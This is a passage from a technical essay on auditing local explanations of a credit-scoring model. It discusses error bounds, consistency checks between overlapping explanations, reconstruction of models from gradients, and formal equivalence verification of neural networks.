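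They prove that the average error on new data is at most the error on the m examples used to fit the rules, plus a term proportional to ρ × C × log m. C measures how flexible the rules are and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ depends on how much the neighbourhoods overlap. It ranges from 1 if they are all the same to √m if none overlap, in which case it cancels the benefit of having more examples.

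In experiments on several standard datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 and the rules still fitted well. The extra term then shrinks roughly as m^−0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as many examples, compared with four times if all the neighbourhoods were the same. Wider neighbourhoods generally brought the errors on old and new data closer together, but they also made the rules fit the old data less well, so an intermediate width worked best.

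For data with many dimensions, such as images, the neighbourhoods people use in practice may hardly overlap, and the bound then provides no useful guarantee. It also applies only to the average over all explanations, so an individual applicant's explanation could be much worse.

### Auditors with more access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's lower bound applies to an auditor who receives a random sample and cannot query the model. If the auditor can choose the inputs, the size of a region matters much less. Suppose at least 1 per cent of a lender's explanations are each wrong on at least 1 per cent of their region. An auditor who tests 300 random explanations, each at 300 random points in its region, has about a 94 per cent chance of finding an error. This takes 90,000 evaluations of the model, however small the regions are.

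Realistic test points are hard to choose. Local loss is a share of the real applicants in a region, not a share of its volume. Dasgupta and colleagues note that one can draw people from the whole population and keep only those who fall in the region, but this may take a long time if few do. If the regions are small, the auditor would again have to draw billions of applicants. A good statistical model of the applicants could generate suitable test points directly, but the results would then depend on that model's accuracy.

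Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outside auditors need more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data, but they leave open which kinds of access would be enough. They also stress that a low explainability loss is only a minimum requirement, because explanations can match a model closely and still mislead people in other ways.

Their results do not cover SHAP, which has no clear region. Later work from the same group, by Günther and colleagues, covers SHAP but concerns what an explanation rules out with certainty, not how likely an error is. By that standard, any finite number of anchors with a precision below 100 per cent can be uninformative. If the model may be a decision tree of any depth and the anchors' boxes do not overlap, such anchors do not rule out any pattern of decisions on a random sample of other applicants.

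An anchor with 95 per cent precision is still useful evidence about a random sample. If the auditor draws ten applicants at random from the anchor's box, all ten could be exceptions to the rule, but the probability is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to extend their framework to arguments like this, which rule out models with high probability rather than certainty.

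## Comparing explanations where regions overlap

An auditor who cannot run more tests on the model can still check the explanations against each other. If two rules apply to the same applicant and one gives a score of 0.62 while the other gives 0.55, at least one of them is wrong by 0.035 or more.

The same arithmetic can show that a claim about accuracy is false. Suppose the lender promises that every rule is within 0.02 of the model throughout its region. Two rules this accurate can differ by at most 0.04 for an applicant in both regions. If two rules differ by 0.07 for such an applicant, at least one of them is off by more than 0.02, but the gap does not show which one.

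Agreement between overlapping explanations is much weaker evidence than disagreement. If someone added 0.1 to every rule in an accurate file, every rule would be wrong, but the rules would agree in the overlaps as well as before. Overlaps also provide no information about applicants outside all the regions. Comparing explanations where they overlap can therefore show that a set contains an error, but not that only one model fits the set.

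The auditor's file may contain few overlaps to compare. Two boxes that each span 0.2 of every feature's range overlap only if the applicants at their centres differ by less than 0.2 in all ten features. Two applicants drawn evenly from the cube meet this condition with probability 0.36¹⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The 10,000 boxes form about 50 million pairs, of which about 1,800 would overlap. On average, at least 63 per cent of the boxes would overlap no other box. Real applicants resemble one another more than evenly drawn ones do, so a real file would probably contain more overlaps.

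### Disagreement that comes from averaging

Two rules can give different answers on an overlap even if each fits its own region as well as possible. Kvinge and colleagues give the example of six researchers, a to f, who have 5, 6, 8, 7, 4 and 5 publications. Researchers a, b, c and d form one collaboration, and c, d, e and f form another. If the explanation of a group is its average, the first collaboration gets 6.5 and the second gets 6. Both averages are correct, but they give different values for c and d, whose own average is 7.5.

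The inconsistency of a region is the largest gap between the model fitted to that region and the model fitted to a smaller region inside it. The two collaborations have inconsistencies of 1 and 1.5. The average for all six researchers is 5.83, so the inconsistency of the whole group is 7.5 − 5.83, or 1.67. The paper gives 3.67, which does not match its averages.

Kvinge and colleagues prove that inconsistency is zero for every possible dataset exactly when fitting a model to a large region and then restricting it to a smaller one gives the same result as restricting the data first and then fitting. A table of each researcher's publications meets this condition, but an average does not. Most local explanations are fitted averages of some kind, so an auditor should expect some disagreement where regions overlap. A large gap suggests that at least one region is too wide for such a simple explanation.

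The paper also compares regional and global fit in ResNet50, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The researchers tested whether the network's internal features distinguish pictures of fruit with the stem facing the camera from those without. They averaged the features of three random examples of each kind, then assigned each remaining picture to the nearer average. They repeated this with different sets of fruit, removing one type at a time to see which removal improved accuracy most. A few types, including one variety of tomato and the Pink Lady apple, most often lowered the accuracy.

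Kvinge and colleagues point out that the features might separate the pictures well for each of two fruits alone but badly for both together. A good fit in each of two regions therefore does not guarantee that some single rule of the same kind fits both.

### Two explanations that agree but cannot be joined

For ordinary functions without memory, rules that agree exactly on every overlap can always be joined into one function. This can fail for machines with states. Wang gives an example with four states and two inputs, a and b:

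| Current state | If the input is a | If the input is b |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | output 0, stay in s0 | output 0, go to s2 |
| s1 | output 1, stay in s1 | output 1, stay in s1 |
| s2 | output 1, go to s1 | output 1, go to s1 |
| s3 | output 1, stay in s3 | output 1, go to s2 |

In the lender's monthly review, *a* could mean that the customer paid the full balance, and *b* could mean that they paid only the minimum. The judge labels both "paid". As before, output 0 keeps the customer's credit limit and output 1 cuts it.

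One region contains s0, s1 and s2. Its explanation has a state p0 that always outputs 0 and a state p1 that always outputs 1. It translates s0 as p0, and both s1 and s2 as p1. The other region contains s1, s2 and s3, and its explanation has a single state, q, which always outputs 1. The regions share s1 and s2. Both explanations predict an endless series of 1s for these states, so the overlap check finds no disagreement.

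Yet no single explanation can agree with both. The judge gives a and b the same label, so any explanation has only one next state after the state that represents s0. This next state must represent both arriving at s0 after a and arriving at s2 after b. Since the explanation of the first region predicts 0 forever from s0, the next state must always output 0. By the same reasoning, the state that follows s3 must also represent arriving at s2 but must always output 1, and no state can always output both 0 and 1.

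The overlap check misses this conflict because it only compares predictions for a machine that starts in s1 or s2. The conflict concerns a machine that arrives in s2 from s0 or s3, which are both outside the overlap.

The example also depends on the fact that Wang allows a state to be translated differently before and after a step. The explanation of the first region translates s2 as p1 if the machine starts there, but as p0 if it has just arrived from s0. The explanation is therefore reliable only one month ahead. If a customer in s0 pays the minimum, the system cuts their limit the following month, but the explanation predicts that the limit will stay the same.

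An auditor who required a single translation for each state would reject this explanation before comparing it with any other. In this machine, no step leads out of either region. When that is true and each region allows all the inputs, explanations that give each state a single translation and agree on the overlaps can be joined. The argument does not apply to regions that customers move between.

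Even when a global explanation exists, it may have to be more complicated than the local ones. In the April talk, Wang describes a machine that keeps a sentiment score from 0 to 3. A positive word raises the score by one and a negative word lowers it by one, but the score never goes below 0 or above 3. The machine outputs "negative" if the new score is 0 or 1 and "positive" if it is 2 or 3.

Two explanatory states are enough to predict the next output when the score is 0, 1 or 2. From 0 the output is always negative, and from 1 or 2 it matches the next word. Two states are also enough for scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the two explanations agree about 1 and 2. But an explanation that predicts the outputs for every sequence of words needs all four states, so it is no simpler than the machine.

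### The trade-off between uniqueness and joining

Whether explanations can always be joined depends on how strictly the auditor compares them. Wang summarises the results for five cases:

| What must match | Does agreement in every region imply agreement overall? | Can explanations that agree on overlaps always be joined? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations themselves, exactly | Yes | Yes |
| A common core (structural agreement) | No | Yes |
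| Outputs for every sequence of inputs (behavioural agreement) | Yes | No |
| Outputs for the region's own inputs (restricted-interface agreement) | Only if every region includes every kind of input | Not in general |
| Outputs for the region's own inputs, when explanations have no memory | Only if every region includes every kind of input | Only if the judge's groups meet a condition on connectedness |

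Only exact matching, in the first row, has an unconditional yes in both columns. Two explanations can match exactly only if they already use the same explanatory machine, so only their translations remain to be joined. But this standard is too strict to be useful, because it also rules out harmless differences such as a spare state.

Structural agreement allows different machines but requires them to share a core, and joining the machines along their cores gives a global explanation. This requirement would have exposed the conflict in the four-state example. A common core would need one state to represent arriving at s2, and that state would have to correspond to both p0 and q, which give different outputs. However, two global explanations can share a core in every region and still differ as wholes.

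Behavioural agreement disregards internal structure, which removes that ambiguity but also leaves out the information about arrivals needed to join the pieces. Wang concludes that the right standard depends on the task. Behavioural agreement is the better choice for the credit auditor, who mainly cares about uniqueness. A developer who wants to combine several teams' circuits into one description of a network has more reason to compare structure.

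### When the judge groups different inputs together

An explanation without memory gives one output for each of the judge's descriptions. For example, if the judge describes applicants only by their income, the explanation must give all applicants with the same income the same score.

Exact local explanations may not combine into a single rule if their regions do not overlap. Suppose a lender scores homeowners by their income and renters by half their income. The explanation for the homeowners' region is "score = income", and the explanation for the renters' region is "score = income / 2". Both are exact, and they cannot conflict because no applicant is in both regions. But no single rule based on income alone fits both regions, because a homeowner and a renter with the same income get different scores.

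The outcome is different if the other feature is savings, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Applicants with the same income now form an unbroken line from no savings to maximum savings. Suppose the regions are open, meaning that each contains a small neighbourhood around each of its points. The line then passes from region to region through overlaps. Along the line, the score cannot change within a region, because the local rule depends only on income, and it cannot change at an overlap, because the rules agree there. Everyone on the line therefore has the same score, and the local rules combine into a single rule that depends only on income.

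Wang proves more generally that local explanations without memory can always be joined if and only if no group splits into separate parts that stay separate in all neighbouring groups. The theorem applies when the model and the judge are continuous, the possible inputs form a closed and bounded set, and the outputs form a connected range, such as all scores from 0 to 1.

The condition about neighbouring groups matters because an isolated break does not let a continuous score vary within a group. If no applicant could have both an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.5, the line of applicants with an income of 0.5 would be split in two. But the lines on either side would be unbroken, and a continuous score that is constant on each of those lines must have the same value on both halves of the split line.

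Wang adds that joining is automatic when the outputs are separate values, such as "approve" and "refuse". This is true if the possible inputs form a single connected piece, because a continuous model cannot jump between separate values, but it fails if the inputs lie in separate pieces. One counterexample, for a judge that sees only income, is a lender that approves every homeowner and refuses every renter.

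### Explanations that are only roughly right

Most local explanations are approximate, so the auditor needs a version of these checks that allows for error. Suppose the tolerance is ε, and the judge gives several applicants from different regions the same description. An explanation without memory gives them all the same output, which must be within ε of the model's output for each applicant.

With two-dimensional outputs, an auditor can sometimes reconcile any two of three regions but not all three together. In Wang's example, three inputs share the same description, and the model's outputs for them are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, √3). These are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. The midpoint of each side is 1 from both of its ends, so a tolerance of 1 is enough for any pair. The best single output for all three is the triangle's centre, (1, 0.577), which is 2/√3, or about 1.155,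 from each corner. A tolerance of 1.1 is therefore enough for every pair but too small for all three.

Reconciling two regions here means finding one output that works for both, which is different from comparing them where they overlap. Each region in the triangle contains a single input, so no two regions overlap and there is nothing to compare.

The number of regions the auditor must check together depends on the dimension of the output. Wang derives this from Helly's theorem about convex sets, which are sets that contain the line segment between any two of their points. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then there is a point shared by all the sets. The outputs within ε of a given point form a ball, which is convex. So if the auditor can reconcile every group of d + 1 regions, they can reconcile all of them.

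A credit score has one dimension, so the auditor only has to check regions in pairs. If a model gives probabilities for k classes, its output has k − 1 dimensions because the probabilities add up to 1, and the auditor has to check k regions at a time. Checking pairs is also enough for exact answers such as "approve".

The number of groups to check grows quickly with group size. Among 10,000 explanations there are about 50 million pairs but 167 billion groups of three. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the auditor would have to check 50,000 regions at a time. A simpler method is to collect all the outputs for one description and calculate the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. One output works for everyone if and only if this radius is at most ε.

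An auditor can rely on checking pairs if a somewhat larger tolerance is acceptable. By Jung's theorem in geometry, if every pair of explanations can be reconciled at tolerance ε, the whole set can be reconciled at ε × √(2d/(d + 1)) in d dimensions. This is 1.155ε in two dimensions, a bound the triangle reaches, and less than 1.42ε in any number of dimensions, so a tolerance 42 per cent larger is always enough.

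Both results concern the largest error, so a good average fit is not enough to apply them. Wang cautions in the talk that they also do not guarantee a continuous explanation. The auditor chooses an output separately for each description, so the choices could jump between two applicants with almost the same income.

### Translations that do not match around a loop

A different problem can arise when each region's explanation uses its own scale or set of concepts, and the auditor has to translate between them. Suppose three teams score applicants on different scales. Converting a score from team A's scale to team B's multiplies it by 2, converting from B's to C's multiplies it by 3, and converting from C's back to A's divides it by 5. Each conversion works for the two teams concerned, but a score of 10 on A's scale becomes 20 on B's, 60 on C's, and 12 back on A's, so no common scale is consistent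 with all three conversions.

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* looks for such mismatches inside language models. It groups the model's internal states into clusters of similar contexts, describes the features in each cluster separately, and estimates how to translate features between overlapping clusters. If translating features around some loop of clusters does not return the original features, no single set of features is consistent with all the translations.

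The paper proves that the auditor needs to check only some of the loops. To find them, the auditor first chooses just enough overlaps to connect all the clusters without forming a loop. Each remaining overlap then completes one loop that must be checked, so 100 clusters with 300 overlaps require checking 201 loops. The paper applies the method to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, and to models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It measures mismatch relative to one way of matching features between clusters, so a mismatch could partly reflect that choice.

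### Counting what the checks leave undetermined

Explanations that pass every overlap check may still leave some quantities undetermined. *SEAM*, the August 2026 paper on scientific machine learning, gives a way to count these quantities when each explanation is a list of numbers and the comparisons are linear.

Let s be the list of all the numbers in all the explanations. A matrix D calculates the disagreements on the overlaps, so Ds = 0 means that the explanations agree on every overlap. Another matrix, O, picks out what the auditor can observe. The blind subspace consists of all the changes to s that alter neither Ds nor Os. Its dimension is the number of independent changes that leave Ds the same, minus the number of those that the observations can detect:

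dim(blind subspace) = dim(ker D) − rank(O on ker D)

Here ker D is the set of changes that leave Ds unchanged.

Suppose two regions overlap, and each region's explanation gives the score u of an applicant in the overlap and the part c of that score due to a hidden cause, such as a confidential fraud check. The full list is (u₁, c₁, u₂, c₂), and the auditor can observe only u₁.

If the overlap check compares only the scores, then Ds = u₂ − u₁. Three independent changes leave this difference the same: raising both scores by the same amount, changing c₁, and changing c₂. Observing u₁ would reveal the first change, which leaves two free directions. For example, if both scores are 0.6, the hidden cause could contribute 0.2 in both regions, or 0.5 in one and −0.1 in the other.

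If the overlap check also compares c, only two changes can pass it: raising both scores together and raising both hidden contributions together. Observing u₁ still detects the first, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 free direction. The hidden contributions must now be equal, but they could both be 0.2 or both be 0.5. To determine their value, the auditor would have to observe c in at least one region.

The same count applies to 10,000 regions connected by overlaps, directly or through other regions. If the auditor observes one score, comparing only scores leaves 10,000 free directions, while comparing both scores and hidden contributions leaves one. But if the boxes are spread evenly through the cube, at least 63 per cent of them, or 6,300, overlap no other box. The hidden contribution in each of these boxes can vary independently, even if the auditor observes every score.

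### What SEAM's experiments found

One of the simplest of the 19 experiments in *SEAM* shows that locally exact explanations can contradict each other. The researchers divided the interval from 0 to 1 into three regions with 10 per cent overlaps. Each region's model was A sin(2πx), with amplitude A set to 1.0 in the first region, 1.5 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Near x = 1/3, where the first two regions meet, their models give about 0.87 and 1.30. The size of the disagreement vector Ds was about 0.71, although each model was exact by its own region's standard.

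They then asked which changes could remove the disagreement. Changing the predicted values removed it, with a squared change of about 0.50. Changing hidden causes could not remove it, because these explanations did not include any.

The researchers found a similar pattern in real data on one household's electricity use. They fitted separate models for winter, spring, summer and autumn with three software packages. With each package, the models explained on average more than 99.9 per cent of the variation within their own seasons, but neighbouring seasons' models disagreed by about 1 kilowatt at the points where the researchers compared them. A control experiment on river flow confirmed that the measure is zero when every region uses the same model.

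Comparing possible repairs can help identify the source of a disagreement, which an overlap check alone does not do. In simulations of a fluid, the researchers either shifted one region's sensor readings or introduced an error into its hidden cause. When the sensors were faulty, correcting the readings had a penalty of 0.08, compared with 1.47 for correcting the hidden cause. When the hidden cause was faulty, correcting it had a penalty of 0.11, compared with 1.39 for correcting the readings. The repair with the lower penalty identified the real fault both times, but the repairs were approximate and left some disagreement.

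The blind-closure experiment tested for changes that would appear in neither the overlaps nor the observations. Each region's closure, the paper's name for the hidden cause, combined two functions, one that affected the sensors and one that did not. The method found a one-dimensional blind subspace that involved only the closures. The researchers then constructed two sets of explanations that differed by more than 0.15 along this direction but had identical predictions and sensor readings. No further comparison of those predictions and readings could have shown which set was right.

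Disagreement on overlaps can sometimes indicate how accurate a model is. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the motion of a fluid, gave it unfamiliar starting conditions and compared its forecasts for overlapping periods. The size of the disagreement correlated at 0.995 with the network's actual error. The variation between five separately trained networks, a common measure of uncertainty, correlated at only 0.71. The evidence is strong but limited to one kind of network, one equation and three kinds of unfamiliar input, and the paper does not propose a general threshold for raising an alarm.

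The method has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It compares regions only in pairs, so it would not detect an obstruction like Wang's triangle. It uses hand-designed linear comparisons and can test only the possible causes that someone has listed. An error smaller than the overlaps may appear only as a faint disagreement spread across several of them. Errors that all the regions share may not appear at all. If every seasonal model overestimated the household's electricity use by 1 kilowatt, Ds would not change, and only a comparison with real meter readings would reveal the error.

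## Using known properties of the model to rule out alternatives

The number of models that fit the auditor's file depends on which models the lender could have built. Günther and colleagues found that 10,000 gradients rule out nothing when the model can be any differentiable function. An auditor who knows that the model belongs to a narrower class can discard every rival outside it, and sometimes only one model is left. The auditor has to learn the class from a source other than the explanations, because models outside it can fit the same file.

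### Linear models

If the score is a linear formula, its gradient is the same list of weights at every input. One gradient gives the auditor all ten weights, and one output gives the constant that the gradient omits.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to a model that turns a weighted sum into a probability p with an S-shaped curve. Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) gives the weights. For example, if p is 0.8 and the gradient for income is 0.08, the weight on income is 0.08/0.16, or 0.5. For images of 784 pixels, recovering the weights takes one gradient and one output instead of 784 outputs.

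The auditor can then test the assumption with the other 9,999 gradients. If any differs from the first, the model is not linear. Even if they all match, the model could still be nonlinear somewhere between the tested applicants.

### Smooth formulas

Networks built from certain smooth functions, such as tanh (an S-shaped curve), are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series, a polynomial (usually infinite) built from the derivatives at that point. By the identity theorem, two analytic functions that agree throughout any open region of a connected domain agree everywhere, so the auditor would need only one box, of any size, instead of a cover.

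On a path out of the region where the functions agree, their difference and all its derivatives start at zero. If they did not all stay zero, there would be a last point up to which they did. By continuity they would be zero at that point too, so the Taylor series of the difference there would be zero, and the difference would stay zero a little further along the path. That contradicts the point being the last, so the functions agree along the whole path.

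Networks built from ReLU units lack this property. The functions 0 and max(0, x − 1) agree for all x below 1 but differ by 2 at x = 3.

Yes/no features limit the theorem even for analytic models. Let h be 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. Adding 0.3(1 − h) to a model's score raises it by 0.3 for everyone except homeowners. Homeowners form a flat slice of the input space, not an open region, so exact agreement on all of them doesn't determine the scores of other applicants.

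The bigger problem is that the agreement has to be exact. The functions 0 and x²⁰ differ by less than one millionth for x between −0.5 and 0.5, but by 1,048,576 at x = 2. Even within the credit model's range of 0 to 1, the gap reaches 1 at x = 1.

A single smooth unit can produce the same effect. Suppose one lender gives everyone a score of 0.6, and another subtracts 0.5/(1 + exp(−100(x − 0.9))) from that score, where x is income. For incomes up to 0.5, the scores differ by less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a computer would return 0.6 from both models at these incomes, and no test that runs them in this arithmetic would detect that their formulas differ. At an income of 1, the second lender's score is about 0.1.

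If a linear rule matched a tanh network exactly in some box, the network would be linear everywhere. The simple rules in the auditor's file can therefore only approximate a nonlinear tanh network, and the theorem does not apply to approximations.

### A limit on how fast the score can change

A limit on the slope bounds how much two models can differ near a tested applicant, even if their scores for that applicant differ slightly. Suppose that, in both models, changing every feature by at most r changes the score by at most Lr. If the models give the tested applicant the same score, each model's score for anyone whose features are all within r of that applicant's is within Lr of the shared score, so the two models' scores for that person differ by at most 2Lr. If the models' scores for the tested applicant differ by up to e, the limit becomes 2Lr + e.

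The test alone cannot give a tighter limit, because one model's output could rise at the maximum rate away from the tested applicant while the other's falls at the same rate.

The auditor can put every possible applicant within 0.1 of a test by dividing each feature's range into five intervals and testing the centre of every box. This takes 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) tests for ten features and about 9.5 × 10¹³ for twenty. If L is 1, the models can then differ by at most 0.2 anywhere. Reducing that limit to 0.02 for ten features would take 50¹⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁷.

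With 10,000 tests, the auditor can get no better guarantee for the whole cube than with 1,024. Splitting each feature into two intervals gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boxes, and a test at the center of each box puts every applicant within 0.25 of a test. Bringing every applicant closer than that takes at least 59,049 tests, because covering the cube with boxes narrower than 0.5 takes at least that many boxes. If L is 1, the best guarantee for the whole cube is a gap of at most 0.5, which is half the range of the score. For an applicant within 0.02 of a tested one, the limit is 0.04, which may be small enough to be useful.

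The auditor also needs a reliable value for L. The steepest of the 10,000 gradients may be too small, because the score could be steeper between those points. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's weights to prove a similar limit. Its tool, SABRE, tries to show that whenever two inputs differ by at most ε in every feature, the outputs differ by at most δ. SABRE follows two runs of the network together and bounds the gap between them at each neuron. If the bounds are too loose, it picks a neuron, considers positive and negative gaps there separately, and tries again. SABRE solved more of the 817 test problems than the tools it was compared with, but it can fail to prove a limit that is true.

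This kind of limit can be more useful than the maximum slope. The wiggly income score 0.5x − 0.001 sin(1000x) has a maximum slope of 1.5, which would allow the score to change by up to 0.15 when income changes by 0.1, but it never changes by more than 0.052.

### How long a global explanation has to be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* uses a similar grid to compare local and global explanations. The paper measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. To explain a model everywhere with an error of at most δ, it divides the cube into boxes and stores one score per box. For d features, the number of boxes grows in proportion to (L/δ)ᵈ. With ten features, L = 1 and δ = 0.1, each feature is split into 16 intervals, which gives about 1.1 trillion boxes. The auditor's grid has fewer boxes because the paper uses straight-line distance.

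The construction proves that an explanation of this length is enough, but a shorter one may also work. For a linear score, eleven numbers are enough. The paper's lower bound implies a minimum length that grows only in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially.

A counting argument shows that some models need explanations whose length is exponential in the number of features. In each of the 9,765,625 boxes of the auditor's grid, the score can have either a bump or a dip, with a height or depth of 0.1L at the centre and zero at the edges. This gives 2^9,765,625 possible models, all within the slope limit. An explanation with an error below 0.1L everywhere shows which boxes have bumps, so each model needs a different explanation. Most of them therefore need one about 9.8 million bits long, or 1.2 megabytes. With twenty features, the figure is about 12 terabytes.

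A local explanation of one box needs only one bit to distinguish a bump from a dip. But the boxes are independent, so even exact explanations of all but one box leave two possible models.

The paper's proof for local explanations also justifies the logarithmic length only for regions with a radius of up to δ/L, where a single score is accurate enough. For larger regions, the proof uses a program that returns a different score for each part of the region, without counting the space needed to store those scores.

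### Known architecture

If the auditor knows a network's architecture, gradients can sometimes determine a nonlinear model completely. Milli and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i max(0, A_i · x)

A_i is the list of unit i's input weights, and w_i is its output weight. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and adds a linear term on the other. These boundaries divide the input space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell.

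Their method recovers the units one at a time:

- Choose a random straight line and compare the gradients at two points on it.
- If the gradients differ, keep halving the interval between the points until it contains only one boundary.
- Subtract the gradients on either side of the boundary, which gives w_i A_i, except that its sign may be reversed.
- Continue along the line until all h units have been found, then use the outputs at 2h further points to work out the signs.

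For example, suppose the score is max(0, income − debt) + 2 max(0, debt), and debt is positive. The gradient is (1, 1) when income is higher than debt and (0, 2) when it is lower. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (1, −1), the weights inside the first unit.

The number of queries grows in proportion to h log(h/δ), where δ is now the acceptable chance of failure, and does not depend on the number of features. With outputs alone, the number of queries would have to grow at least in proportion to h times the number of features.

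The theorem assumes that the units have no constant terms and that their weight lists are linearly independent, so a network with ten features can have at most ten units. The auditor must also be able to choose the inputs, including pairs that are very close together but on opposite sides of a boundary. A file of explanations for real applicants may contain no such pairs.

Knowing the architecture is not enough for deeper networks. Berner and colleagues proved that guaranteeing accuracy everywhere can take an infeasible number of tests even when the architecture is known. Their networks had enough layers to produce a bump inside a small box, which a random line would almost certainly miss. In the networks that Milli and colleagues study, a random line crosses every boundary with probability 1 because each boundary extends across the whole input space.

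For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the copy of a convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when it was trained on outputs alone. On small colour photographs, the same type of network needed 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, the reduction was only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the researchers tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18, so a wrong guess about the architecture can remove most of the benefit.

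The experiments measured the copies' accuracy on the true labels, not their agreement with the original model. They therefore show that gradients make it easy to build a useful copy, which is weaker than showing that the copy computes the same function.

Later work has removed the need for real data. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, earlier data-free methods had to estimate gradients from many outputs. The MEGEX method uses the gradient explanations directly. Under its assumptions, each training step is the same as it would be with full access to the original model.

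### Access to the weights

An auditor who has the weights has the whole model, so there are no alternatives to rule out. It is still difficult to work out what the model does across a region with infinitely many inputs. Formal verification software searches such a region for an input that breaks a stated rule. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, proving that no such input exists establishes the rule for the whole region, while a test checks only one input.

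Equivalence checking applies this to two networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines two networks as ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in it. An auditor could compare the lender's current model with last year's, or with one of the local explanations, since a linear rule is a very simple network. This would give the auditor a proof about the whole region instead of an average over sampled points.

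The tool VeryDiff tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. Suppose one network calculates 0.50x + 0.1 and the other 0.49x + 0.1, for x between 0 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.59, which would allow a gap of up to 0.5. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.01x, so the gap is at most 0.01. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies the method to two copies of one small network and gets a difference of exactly zero.

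Proving ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so a difference larger than ε is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) notes that most methods that follow a whole set of inputs through a network scale poorly to large networks with many inputs.

On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 150 cases and found a difference in 153. A leading general-purpose verifier proved equivalence in 121 and found a difference in 150. On networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases, compared with the verifier's 175, but found differences in only 62, compared with 110. The regions tested for the digits covered only limited changes to particular images.

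Simplifying a network usually changes its top answer for at least a few inputs in a large region, so Teuber and colleagues require the same top answer only where the original network's confidence is above a threshold. A credit auditor could similarly exclude applicants close to the line between approval and refusal.

Another option is to allow a small share of exceptions. Li, Song and Li (2026) certify in *SimCert* that a network and its compressed copy nearly agree on, for example, 99.99 per cent of a region. Their collision-avoidance networks have 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Their largest network, for colour photographs, has five layers of 2,048 neurons, but they varied only 30 of its 3,072 inputs. With 5 per cent of the neurons removed, the certified radius was 0.37, against 0.31 without exceptions. The exceptions, though only 0.01 per cent of the region, could still fill a box that spans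 74 per cent of the region's range in each of the 30 inputs.

Researchers are also applying these proofs to circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) joins a model and a candidate circuit into one network, then certifies that their outputs for the correct answer differ by at most a set amount throughout a neighbourhood of an input. If a circuit passes, the bound also holds for inputs in that neighbourhood that nobody sampled.

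The auditor could put the regulator's question about income in a similar form. The software would compare two runs of the lender's network, on applicants who differ only in income, and try to prove that the applicant with the higher income never gets a lower score. A credit model with ten inputs and a few hundred neurons is close in size to the collision-avoidance networks, so the software may be able to give a definite answer.

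### Unique explanations of models that are not unique

Some global explanations are unique even when local ones are not. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study models that make a yes/no decision from yes/no features. A set of features is locally sufficient for an applicant if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if it is locally sufficient for every applicant.

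Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions. For an applicant who meets all ten, any five conditions are sufficient, so there are 252 equally small local explanations. The only globally sufficient set contains all ten conditions.

Bassan and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one minimal globally sufficient set, because if two sets S and T are both globally sufficient, so are the features they share. To see why, suppose two applicants match on the shared features. Changing the first applicant's features outside S to the second applicant's values leaves the decision the same, because S is sufficient. Any features that still differ lie outside T, so changing them doesn't affect the decision either. All the features now match the second applicant's, so both applicants must get the same decision.

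The proof uses an applicant who has some features from each person, so it requires every combination of features to be possible. If two databases record the same fact about each applicant, either record alone may be sufficient for real applicants, in which case the minimal set is no longer unique.

Even when the minimal set is unique, it does not identify the model. A lender that requires applicants to meet both of two conditions and a lender that requires them to meet at least one have the same minimal set, which contains both conditions. Ten of the 16 possible decision rules for two yes/no features share that set.

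Local evidence can more easily show that a feature belongs to the set than that it does not. A feature belongs if changing it alone would reverse the decision for at least one possible applicant. Finding one such applicant in the auditor's file proves that the feature belongs, but finding none among 10,000 applicants does not rule it out unless those applicants cover every possible combination of feature values.

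The cost of finding the smallest sufficient set depends on the type of model. In this table, "fast" means that the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem:

| Model | Smallest set for one applicant | Smallest set for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Linear classifier | Fast | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, believed to be harder still | coNP-complete |

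For trees and networks, the global problem is easier because there is only one minimal set to find, while the local problem may have exponentially many candidates. With a network, the auditor can start with all the features and use a verifier to check whether each can be removed, which takes one check per feature.

For linear classifiers, by contrast, finding which features can ever change a decision can be harder than explaining a single decision. To explain the decision for one applicant, the auditor can rank the features by their contribution and keep the largest. Across all applicants, a feature with a small weight can change a decision only if some combination of the other weights brings the total close enough to the threshold. Finding such a combination can be hard when there are many features. With ten yes/no features, the auditor can check all 1,024 possible applicants, but with 40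 there are about a trillion. One gradient and one output can therefore determine a linear score completely and still leave the auditor with a difficult calculation.

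## Testing explanations outside the data they were made from

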